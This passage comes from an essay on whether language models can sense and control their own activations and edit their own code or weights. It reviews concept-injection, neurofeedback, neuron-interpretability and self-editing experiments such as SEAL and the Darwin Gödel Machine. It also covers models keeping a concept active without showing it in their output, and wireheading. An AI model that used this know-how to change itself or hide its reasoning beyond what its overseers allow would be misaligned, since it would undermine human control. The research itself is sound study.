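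The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network with random parameters. It was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% in a control test. A change to the activations therefore leaves a trace that later layers can easily read. Rubin and colleagues point out that a model could learn to report this trace without being able to report how it reasons. The paths that Haiku uses to add also leave traces, since researchers found them, but Haiku did not draw on those traces when it explained the sum.

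### Tuning a model's interests

Concept injection also tests Hofstadter's doubt that anyone could make an intelligent program smarter, more creative or more interested in baseball by adjusting a few locations in its memory.

For interests, this now looks too pessimistic. Adding a concept vector can make a model keep returning to that concept, and researchers can find the vector by recording some activations and subtracting, without a theory of how each number contributes. Hofstadter was right that there is no single location, because the vector changes many numbers at once (5,120 in OLMo 3 32B), but adding it is still a simple, low-level adjustment.

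His doubts about intelligence and creativity still stand, since making a model talk about poetry doesn't make it a better poet. He also warned that too much interference would damage the program. Lindsey's experiments support this, since strong injections could leave Claude preoccupied with the injected concept and unable to answer the question. After a strong injection of "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, as if it were a person.

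This control is external, because the researchers choose and add the vector. The model often cannot detect that they have done so.

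## Language models asked to change their own activations

Besides reporting on its activations, a language model might be able to strengthen a concept in them when asked. Its activations change with every word it processes, so to show that it has this kind of control, researchers have to request a particular change, check whether it happens, and rule out the possibility that the text alone caused it.

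### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. The models wrote the same sentence in both cases, so any difference could appear only in their activations.

Lindsey compared the activations at each token, a, with the concept vector for the word, c, using their cosine similarity:

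similarity = (a · c) / (|a| |c|).

Here a · c means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of a · a. The similarity is 1 if a and c point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The bread vector from the earlier example is (1, 0, 4). If the activations at some token are (3, 5, 0), their similarity to it is 3/(5.83 × 4.12), or about 0.12. If thinking about bread changes them to (3, 5, 2), the similarity rises to 11/(6.16 × 4.12), or about 0.43.

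All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The signal came in bursts on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern. Even when told not to think about the word, most models represented it somewhat more strongly than unrelated words. Similarly, Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported in 1987 that volunteers who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one.

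The difference between the two instructions appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. In the older Claude 3 models, the representation of the word was still present in the final layer, which determines the next token, as if the model were about to write the word. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the normal level by that layer, so the model could represent aquariums with almost no effect on what it wrote.

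Mentioning aquariums in the prompt does not explain these results. When Lindsey had the user remark "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", the difference was much smaller or absent. Promising a reward if the model thought about the word worked about as well as an instruction, but making the reward depend on whether the user thought about it worked poorly.

This is control by content, as when the patients made a picture of Bill Clinton more visible by thinking about him. It may not require any access, since the instruction names the concept and the model can carry it forward without checking its own state. Lindsey suggests that the model probably uses much the same mechanisms as it would to write about aquariums, and that these need not involve introspective awareness.

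### Neurofeedback with labelled sentences

In neurofeedback, the subject sees only a score, without being told what it measures, and has to find out what changes it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They gave a model first-person sentences describing moral and immoral acts and measured how far each one moved the model's activations along a chosen direction. They labeled the sentences on one side 1 and the others 0.

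The model then read up to 256 labelled sentences and had to imitate one of the labels. In one version, it wrote a new sentence. In another, the researchers inserted a random sentence as the model's reply, so it could not succeed by choosing its words.

The researchers fitted some of the directions to separate moral sentences from immoral ones, so those directions had an obvious meaning. Others were principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, so component 512 captures very little.

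The models could shift their activations most along the moral direction, and more along early components than late ones. The shifts were generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the shifts were much smaller, and close to zero in the early layers. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the directions a model can control span far fewer dimensions than its activations have. They compared this to the few patterns of activity available to monkeys controlling a cursor.

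Even within this space, the control was imprecise. Ji-An and colleagues found that prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

### What the labels give away

A model might also succeed without any access to its activations. If the sentences with label 1 describe kind acts and those with label 0 describe cruel ones, the model can write about a kind act, as anyone who read the examples could. The meaning of that sentence will move the model's activations in the moral direction.

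Singh and colleagues tested this on a related task in which the model had to report a new sentence's label. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes it. For labels derived from principal components, these classifiers were at least as accurate as the model, even though they had no access to the later activations. So even a direction with no obvious meaning can produce labels that are easy to guess from the words.

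They also shuffled the moral labels before fitting a direction to them. The resulting direction was arbitrary. It still described the model's activations, but it no longer matched the morality of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. Singh and colleagues point out that the same problem affects the control task, since the models may only have been controlling what they wrote.

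This shows that the original success was not evidence of access. The models may still have had access, because Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models do badly on directions with little meaning or variance, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels may be one of these.

The version with a supplied sentence has a similar weakness. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the model still reads the labelled examples, so it can plan to write something moral. The plan may show in the model's activations even though the researchers have replaced the sentence it would have written. A monkey that raises a neuron's firing rate by imagining a movement does something comparable. Planning a moral sentence would still count as control by content, but the model would have learned what to plan from the text, not from its activations.

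### The same sentence every time

Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. They told a model to maximise a score but to output only one given sentence, and repeated this for 50 turns. After each turn, a classifier used the model's activations to estimate the probability p that the sentence was, for example, positive in sentiment. In some sessions, the score was 100p, rounded down. In others, it was 100 minus that number, so the model had to lower p to raise its score. In a third group, the scores were random.

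When the sentences were neutral in sentiment, the classifier's estimate rose during all three kinds of session, including those with random scores. If Aoki and colleagues had rewarded only positivity and left out the sessions with opposite scores, they might have mistaken this drift for learning.

They compared the final turns of the sessions with opposite scores, using both the activations and the models' own judgements of the sentences, across four models, three kinds of content and five depths in the network. This made 120 comparisons. In 45 of them, the difference was significant and in the right direction, but it was always less than half a standard deviation. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of its 30 comparisons, and the larger Qwen3-32B in 6 of 30.

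Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models do not show reliable control. That is fair, but 45 successes are far more than we would expect by chance, so some of the models probably had a little control in some settings. The models wrote the sentences themselves and copied them correctly 93.7% of the time on average, so there is a small possibility that differences in the text affected the results.

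### Comparing a model with another writer

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish three possible explanations for a change in a model's score. The model may have learned from the conversation which sentences score well, it may be choosing sentences by consulting its own activations, or it may be changing how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. Each experimental design leaves different explanations open.

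| Who chooses the sentence | Learning from the conversation | Consulting its own activations to choose | Processing the sentence differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | possible | possible | possible |
| Another model | possible | excluded | possible |
| The researchers, who keep it fixed | excluded | excluded | possible |

Baldelli and colleagues had each of five models write sentences for itself and for the other four. The writer always saw a score based on the activations of the model reading the sentences. If a model uses its own activations when it writes, it should be better at changing its own score than another equally skilled model would be.

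The experiment used 42 measures of the activations. Six had clear meanings, such as sentiment or truthfulness, and the other 36 were meant to be hard to guess from the text. These included random directions among the principal components, directions that another program could not reconstruct from the words, and measures of how sharply the activations changed direction from one token to the next. On each measure, 100 points covered the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the values for ordinary sentences.

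After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points in the requested direction, compared with sessions that used random scores. Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11 points, and the other three models had moved theirs by less than one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts.

To make the comparison fair, Baldelli and colleagues predicted each result by adding together the average effect, the writer's skill and how easily the reader's scores move. Suppose the average effect is 7 points, Gemma's skill as a writer adds 15, and the ease of moving its scores adds 1. We would then expect Gemma to move its own scores by 23 points without any inside information. Only a shift of more than 23 points would suggest that it had used information about its activations. No model moved its own scores significantly more than predicted.

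So a writer can learn to move even an obscure measure by trying sentences and watching the score. The results also limit how much the models could have been changing the way they processed sentences. A large change in Gemma or Qwen would have moved its scores whoever was writing, but the scores stayed still when Mistral or OLMo wrote the sentences.

In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns. The model generated nothing, so sessions with the same sentence and the same instructions differed only in the scores on display. Ten models took part. For each of them, Baldelli and colleagues calculated

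gap = (real − random when raising) − (real − random when lowering),

where "real" and "random" are the average measurements in sessions with real and random scores. If real feedback pushed a measurement up by 3 points whatever the goal, the gap would be zero. If it pushed the measurement up by 1 point when the goal was to raise it and down by 0.8 when the goal was to lower it, the gap would be 1.8.

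Seven models had gaps within 0.2 points of zero. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1. Gemma-4-31B's was only 0.4. The gap adds movement in both directions, whereas Gemma's 24 points were movement in one direction, so these effects are even smaller by comparison than they look. Telling the models how the score was calculated made no difference to the two Qwen models. Gemma's effect on the last turn appeared only when it had this information.

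Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that random scores might affect a model differently when it is trying to raise a measurement than when it is trying to lower one. A model's activations could also change because it was doing well or badly. Such changes would probably raise some of the 42 measures and lower others, whatever the goal, so they seem unlikely to explain a consistent gap. The three models therefore probably have some real control, but very little, and nobody knows how they exercise it.

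People have had an advantage in such experiments because practice changes the connections in their brains. Ji-An and colleagues note that animals learning to control a neuron often train for hours or days, while the models' parameters stayed fixed. They suggest that experimenters could make the comparison closer by using drugs to disrupt lasting changes in an animal's synapses. Training a model on the feedback would also make the comparison closer, and might give the model much more control.

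### Raising a concept but not placing it

Models do much better when the instruction names a concept. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran an extended version of Lindsey's test on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and ten concepts, including bread, milk and volcanoes, and discarded trials in which the model copied the sentence badly.

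They measured how far the activations extended in the direction of the concept, (a · c)/|c|, so that a change in the overall size of the activations would count too. In the earlier example, this measure rises from about 0.7 to 2.7 when the model thinks about bread. They divided the increase by the measure's standard deviation across sentences when there was no instruction. If the standard deviation was 0.2, the increase of 2 would be 10 standard deviations. Half of the 25 models scored above 8, but the two GPT-OSS models scored below 1.

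Most models could also adjust the strength of the concept in their activations. Kowalski and colleagues asked them to think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, and checked whether the measured strengths followed that order. On a rank correlation where 1 means they always did, 11 models scored at least 0.9. Asking models to think about the concept "intensely" strengthened it less consistently, and in one Mistral model weakened it.

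Models had less control over where the concept appeared. When asked to think about it only at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, most models shifted it in the right direction, with the best results at the end. But they did not start or stop precisely at a specified point, such as after the fourth word, and they failed to confine the concept to adjectives or to punctuation. Without instructions about where to think about it, the concept tends to be strongest on punctuation and words like "the", perhaps because copying these leaves more spare capacity.

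Finally, Kowalski and colleagues asked the models to think about the concept only at a particular layer. To score layer 20, for example, they compared the concept's strength at that layer when the instruction named layer 20 with its average strength at that layer across the instructions for all the named layers. No model succeeded. The highest score was 0.054 standard deviations, from a Qwen model that could raise a concept's strength by more than 11 standard deviations. The table shows three models that differ widely in their other abilities.

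| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a concept (standard deviations) | 13.96 | 6.08 | 0.83 |
| Grade it at four intensities (rank correlation) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Place it in part of the sentence (standard deviations) | 4.82 | 3.44 | 0.18 |
| Confine it to one layer (standard deviations) | 0.027 | 0.034 | −0.002 |

This is the clearest contrast yet between control by content and control by element. The models could set the strength of "bread" but could not choose which layer represented it. Even choosing a layer would fall short of controlling a single element, since each layer has thousands of activations.

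The design of the networks may explain some of this failure. Each layer adds its output to a running total and passes that total to the next layer. If layer 20 adds "bread" to the total, it will still be there at layer 21 unless something removes it. Ji-An and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments, where the shift built up over the layers and then levelled off, until the last layer largely erased it. Kowalski and colleagues add that models exercise most of their control in the deeper half of the network, and a layer cannot affect the layers before it.

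The models also had no feedback on this task. Asking a model to use layer 20 is rather like asking someone to contract a particular motor unit without showing them a recording of it. The model may have no pathway for doing so, or it may have one that it has never had reason or opportunity to learn to use. Neurofeedback based on the difference between two layers could help distinguish these possibilities. Baldelli and colleagues included four measures of roughly this kind among their 42, but they reported the average effect across all measures.

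Control by content does not seem to depend on size or general ability. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and weaker models, had the highest overall score, and in most families newer models did worse than older ones. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may control their activations in subtler ways that the test misses. The ability also develops without any training aimed at it. In two OLMo models, the overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end.

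Models can also keep a concept active while doing a difficult task. Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials while thinking about a concept, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 11% as the problems got harder. The concept's activation stayed above its normal level at nearly every difficulty, and thinking about the concept did not make the answers worse. The content does not have to be a word from the instruction. Baldelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which a model counted the characters in each line of a text without writing down the count, and the correct number appeared in its activations.

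### Neurons with one main job

The contrast between content and element would be less sharp if each concept had its own neuron, because a model thinking about bread would then operate only the bread neuron. A neuron in a language model is a unit inside a layer that computes one number from the running total, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the total. All the control experiments described here measured the running total rather than single neurons.

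For years, most researchers thought single neurons were too muddled to study, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate halves and estimated that about 90% of the halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures seem to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which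 does not contain those letters together.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computation as concisely with neurons as with the features they extract by training a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when those neurons will be active.

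*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the running total. It reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. For example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, although the two topics seem unrelated.

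However, even if each neuron represents only one concept, a concept may be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to predict text almost as well as before. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons. The largest needs only 21.5%, but that is about twenty times as many neurons.

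If fifty neurons each contribute to "bread", a model that thinks about bread will probably activate many of them together. Its control may be fairly selective, since it could leave most unrelated neurons alone, but it still could not control one of the fifty individually. The failure to confine a concept to one layer is further evidence of this limit, because it suggests that the thought affects neurons across much of the network.

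Even if each concept had exactly one neuron, a model that thought about bread would be choosing the concept, not the neuron. It would still be controlling its activations by content, though as finely as if it controlled them by element.

A model could come closer to choosing the neuron if it had a list of what each neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their functions from outside the model, and found that adding the neurons' vectors could steer it about as well as trained methods. Someone could give the same list to a model and ask it to activate a neuron identified by number. The model could look up the neuron, find that it adds "John", and think about people called John.

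This would be a better test than asking for a layer by number, because the list would link the number to something the model can think about. A stricter test would name one of two neurons that both add "John" and ask the model to activate it without activating the other. The model would have to find a difference between the neurons and think of something that activates only the named one, so thinking about people called John would not be enough.

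## AI systems that edit their own weights or code

A system that cannot sense its own implementation may still be able to open the file that stores it. A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers in a file, and a model that can run programs can load that file, change some of the numbers and save the result. This route is external, because any other program with the same permissions could make the same changes.

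### The case for self-access

Hofstadter thought an intelligent program must not gain access to its own circuits. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, published as a book chapter in 2007). He agrees with Hofstadter about people. We can think about our thoughts "but not thoughts about individual neurons", and someone who remembers a birthday party does not remember her hippocampus storing the memory. But he attributes this to evolution. Deliberate thought arose late, on top of systems that had evolved without it. Evolution also can't easily redesign a low level once higher levels depend on it. For example, it can't change which amino acid a piece of DNA stands for without making millions of other changes at once. Human designers can plan coordinated changes, so they could build what Yudkowsky calls a seed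 AI, a system designed from the start to understand and modify itself.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) suggests giving a system that edits its own code a sense for code, comparable to sight. Its example is two programs that compute the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One program finds the eighth number by calling itself to find the seventh and the sixth. The other counts up from the start and remembers only the last two numbers. A programmer has to work out that the programs compute the same thing, but a mind with a sense for code might see it directly, as we see that a blue object is still blue under a yellow lamp.

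Sotala suggests that a digital mind could avoid the harm Hofstadter feared by testing its changes on thousands of copies of itself. It would still have to understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes were sensible. An AI might be able to read its own design documents, but an upload, a human mind copied into software, would have none and might understand itself no better than neuroscientists understood the brain.

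In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would need more than access to its own code to improve itself. He wrote that a real AI would be no more a computer program than a human is a cell, so it would not automatically share a computer's strengths. He expected a young AI to improve only small parts of itself, using measures of success supplied by its programmers. At first it would only make its code run faster. Later it would recognise what pieces of code were for, then invent and test new algorithms, and finally connect its understanding of intelligence with both its introspection and its source code. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote on a mailing list that many of his opinions had changed since the paper, but these stages are still useful for judging what researchers have built.

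### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that could rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the change would help. As Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *Gödel Machines*, it starts with an ordinary problem solver, which might control a robot, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and the goal. The goal is typically to maximise the expected total reward from the present time t until the end of the machine's life, T:

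u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

The proof searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine, together with attempted proofs that doing so would be worthwhile. It is looking for a theorem of the form

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is).

When the machine finds such a theorem, it carries out the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. The theorem compares the rewrite with leaving the code as it is, which would include searching further and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. It therefore shows that rewriting now is better than waiting.

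The proof doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. Suppose the machine has 10¹² steps left and will spend a tenth of them on one subroutine. A rewrite that takes a million steps and doubles the subroutine's speed saves 5 × 10¹⁰ steps, so it is worthwhile if spare time has any value.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes to a program beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding program depends on the task and on how developers trained the underlying model, and a proof would need axioms that describe all of this in great detail. Gödel's theorem adds a limit in principle, because some improvements may be real but unprovable. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore these, since it only makes changes it can prove beneficial. Schmidhuber rightly replies that humans couldn't prove them either,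 but humans can adopt a change because it worked when they tried it.

Even a short proof may take too long to find. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time equal to its prior probability. If there are 10 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If it takes 20 steps to run, the search could need about 2 × 10²¹ steps, or about 60,000 years at a billion steps a second. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but only after finding a proof that the change would help.

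Schmidhuber calls the machine "conscious" because it can inspect and modify its entire behaviour, which is a claim about access rather than experience. That access also depends on the machine's designer, as it did for the inhabitants of the Game of Life who read a blueprint of their metapixels. If one of the designer's axioms misdescribed the hardware, a valid proof could lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite.

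### Rewriting the code around a model

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its code instead of requiring proof that they help. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent reads the records of its attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its program, which produces a new agent. The new agent joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code. The system then chooses another agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. It also keeps low-scoring agents, because a change that does harm at first may make a later improvement possible.

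The first agent solved 20.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included a tool for editing a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best. When the researchers used the original agent to make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that later agents had become better at modifying agents.

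The language models stayed fixed throughout. When the researchers ran the first and best SWE-bench programs with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first scored 19.0% and the best 59.5%. The improvement was therefore in the tools and routines around the model. If the model were the part that thinks, this would be like a woman reorganising her desk and writing better checklists without changing her brain.

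Other systems change more of this surrounding program, or change it while it is in use. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets an agent rewrite the procedure that generates its successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, and Gödel Agent, which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine and patches its own running program.

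### Writing its own training material

Developers usually change a model's weights by gradient descent, an algorithm that measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training text and sometimes chooses settings such as the size of the adjustments. Gradient descent then changes the weights. The researchers also trained the model to produce more of the texts and settings that had worked well.

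In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights read a passage and listed its implications. After training on the passage and the list, it had to answer questions without seeing the passage again.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's first attempts at a list | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by the larger model GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
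| The passage and the model's list after it had learned what worked | 47.0% |

In another experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. It succeeded in 20% of attempts at first and 72.5% after learning which choices worked. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

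When the model learned several passages in sequence, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. This resembles Hofstadter's supermarket example, where grocery prices displaced the memory of a parking space. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that each update must pass to be kept. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) gives the model more choice about how to train itself, but a fixed algorithm still changes the weights.

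SEAL changes its weights through the content it writes, without reading or selecting any of them. Zweiger and colleagues note that giving a model all its weights as input is infeasible. They compare SEAL to a student who rewrites her notes before an exam. Studying changes many connections in the student's brain, but she doesn't choose which ones. Unlike the student, SEAL needs an external program to train it on what it has written.

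### Editing the weights directly

In November 2026, two groups let models write the changes to their weights without gradient descent. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, worked with four sizes of the model Qwen3.5. Each model received its own weights, its marked answers to maths problems and a report on how it tended to fail. It could write code to edit the weights, examine its activations and run a limited number of tests. One tool reduced what a matrix of weights, W, contributes to the activations along a direction u:

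new W = W − αuuᵀW.

The vector u has length 1, and α sets how much of the component along u to remove. Suppose u is (1, 0) and the original matrix would add (3, 5) to the activations. The edited matrix adds (1.5, 5) if α is 0.5 and (0, 5) if α is 1.

The largest model, with 27 billion weights, often failed because it ran out of space before answering. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. Its best edit reduced these failures and raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the eight sessions that produced this edit, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the rest. Each session began from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones.

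None of the smaller models improved itself. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion made random changes, got every test problem wrong and withdrew its edits. The one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Hofstadter had warned of this kind of damage, though here it affected only a copy of the model. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Their evidence is limited, since each smaller model had one session on its own weights and even the largest model withdrew its edit in its first session. But *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents carrying out tasks in an environment. Of four sizes, only the agent with 27 billion weights found a lasting improvement.

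Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the largest model by filling eight rows of one matrix with random numbers with 200 times the usual spread. The copy could then solve none of the maths problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix without seeing the original values, and wrote new ones that raised the copy's score to 33.0%. On image tasks, which the undamaged model had not used in making the repair, the copy recovered 83% of the original model's accuracy. Fan and colleagues compare this to a doctor treating herself, but the model making the repair was undamaged and was working on a separate copy.

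In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the edited model makes the next edit. In each of five generations, a model wrote eight candidate edits to itself, and the researchers merged the best one into its weights if it improved the model's score on 500 hidden problems. Accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. With four answers per problem, that is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The third generation's edit added only two correct answers on the hidden set, and the fifth generation found no improvement. The experiment shows that an edited model can go on to edit itself again, but it is weak evidence that a model gets better at doing so.

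### Having the weights and understanding them

A model with a file of its 27 billion weights does not know which ones to change, just as a patient with a scan of her brain does not know what a surgeon should change. Both groups partly solved this problem by giving the models tools that researchers already use on neural networks. Zhang and Li also suggested a method in their instructions. The model averages its activations on problems it got wrong, subtracts the average for problems it got right, and removes the resulting direction from a layer's output. It can do this without knowing why the direction is associated with wrong answers.

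These models can set any weight they have permission to edit, so they can control individual elements through an external route. In practice, they change many weights at once. Removing one direction from a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns can change all 25 million weights, although the model chooses only the direction and how much of it to remove. A tendency to repeat sentences isn't stored in one weight, just as, in Hofstadter's example, nobody could find the number 35 in the shared computer. But the model can still change that tendency if it finds a direction that affects it. In Yudkowsky's terms, the model can invent changes and test them against a measure of success, but it has no theory connecting its weights to its intelligence.

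It is also unclear whether a model can edit itself better than another model could. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a stronger model edited a much smaller one. Researchers could test for privileged access by comparing how well two equally capable models edit themselves and each other, as Baldelli and colleagues did with control of activations.

### Whether the same mind changed itself

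The systems differ in whether a change reaches the system that chose it.

| System | What it changes | Where the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Any of its software | The running program |
| Gödel Agent | Its program | The running program |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Its tools | The running agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The program around a fixed model | A new agent |
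| Hyperagents | That program and the procedure for making successors | A new agent |
| SEAL | Weights, by writing training text | The retrained model |
| Fan and colleagues | Weights, directly | An edited copy |
| Zhang and Li | Weights, directly | An edited copy, which makes the next edit |

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the editor runs on the original weights for the whole session, so strictly speaking it controls the implementation of a copy, not its own. The unchanged original and the edited copy could also run side by side afterwards.

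A woman who chooses an operation under general anaesthetic wakes up changed, and nobody doubts that she is the same person. But her body has persisted and she remembers making the decision, whereas an edited model has no record of the editing session unless someone supplies one. Developers could make the cases more alike by loading the new weights in the middle of a conversation, so that the edited model continued from the text in which the original had planned the edit. Whether it would then be the same mind depends on what makes a mind the same over time, which philosophers also dispute for people. The answer could matter to a model that wanted to become more patient, because the edit might only create a patient successor.

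Testing edits on copies makes self-modification safer, but it also makes it less clear that the mind has modified itself. A program that patches itself while running changes the same system that chose the edit. This is a clearer case of self-modification but a riskier one, because a bad edit can damage the program's ability to notice or undo it.

### People acting on their own bodies

People have no copies of themselves to practise on. In April 1961 Leonid Rogozov, the only doctor at a Soviet station in Antarctica, developed appendicitis. A blizzard made evacuation impossible, so he removed his own appendix. According to LITFL's *April 30*, two colleagues without medical training helped him, one by holding the wound open and the other with a mirror. DocCheck says he injected a local anaesthetic and made a cut 10 to 12 cm long. In his diary, quoted in The Next Web's *Soviet surgeon removes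 his own appendix in Antarctica, 1961* (2011), he complained that the mirror showed everything backwards, and he worked mainly by touch. He injured another part of his gut and had to sew it up. After 30 to 40 minutes he was so weak and dizzy that he had to keep stopping to rest. LITFL's *Leonid Rogozov* reports that he finished the operation and was back at his normal duties within two weeks.

When Rogozov removed his own appendix, he knew where to cut because he had studied other people's bodies. As the patient, he had a worse view than another surgeon would have had, but he could feel when he needed to rest. The operation also impaired him. He could recover from dizziness by resting, but a surgeon operating on her own brain might destroy the skill she needed to finish.

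Drugs are a much easier external route, but a less precise one. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that promotes sleepiness. People can use caffeine without knowing how it works, but they can't choose which neurons it affects, because the blood carries it throughout the brain. Sotala suggests that an upload could imitate the effects of drugs or neurosurgery by altering its simulated neurons. The upload could presumably limit a drug's effect to particular neurons, but it would have to know which ones to choose.

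Brain stimulation allows more precise adjustment. Some people with Parkinson's disease have electrodes deep in the brain and a handheld controller that lets them vary the stimulation within limits set by a doctor. A patient can adjust her own brain while it runs by trying a setting, feeling whether her tremor eases and changing it back if she wants. But a surgeon chose where the electrodes went, and each one affects a great many neurons.

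A person or machine that can adjust its own brain might also change the feelings it uses to judge the result. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. Sotala uses the term "wireheading" for a mind that modifies itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. For example, an upload grieving for dead friends might give itself the delusion that they were alive, and then no longer want to remove it. Schmidhuber's machine could change its goals only if it proved that the change was good by its existing goals. Zhang and Li use a simpler safeguard, in which a fixed marking program, rather than the model, decides which edits to keep.

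## A simulated brain and the question of which level is conscious

A language model that edits its weights changes numbers in a file, not the transistors that store them. Whether those numbers are the model's own lower level depends on what the model is, and the same question arises for a computer that simulates a human brain.

Suppose engineers copy a woman's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron. The computer stores a voltage for each neuron and recalculates it thousands of times per simulated second. In a very simple version, the voltage falls by a tenth at each step, then rises by the input from other neurons, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches 15. A neuron at 10 first falls to 9, so an input of 3 brings it to 12 and it doesn't fire, while an input of 7 brings it to 16 and it does. These voltages are numbers in memory, which the chips hold as patterns of charge. The simulated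 woman talks, remembers her childhood and says that she is conscious.

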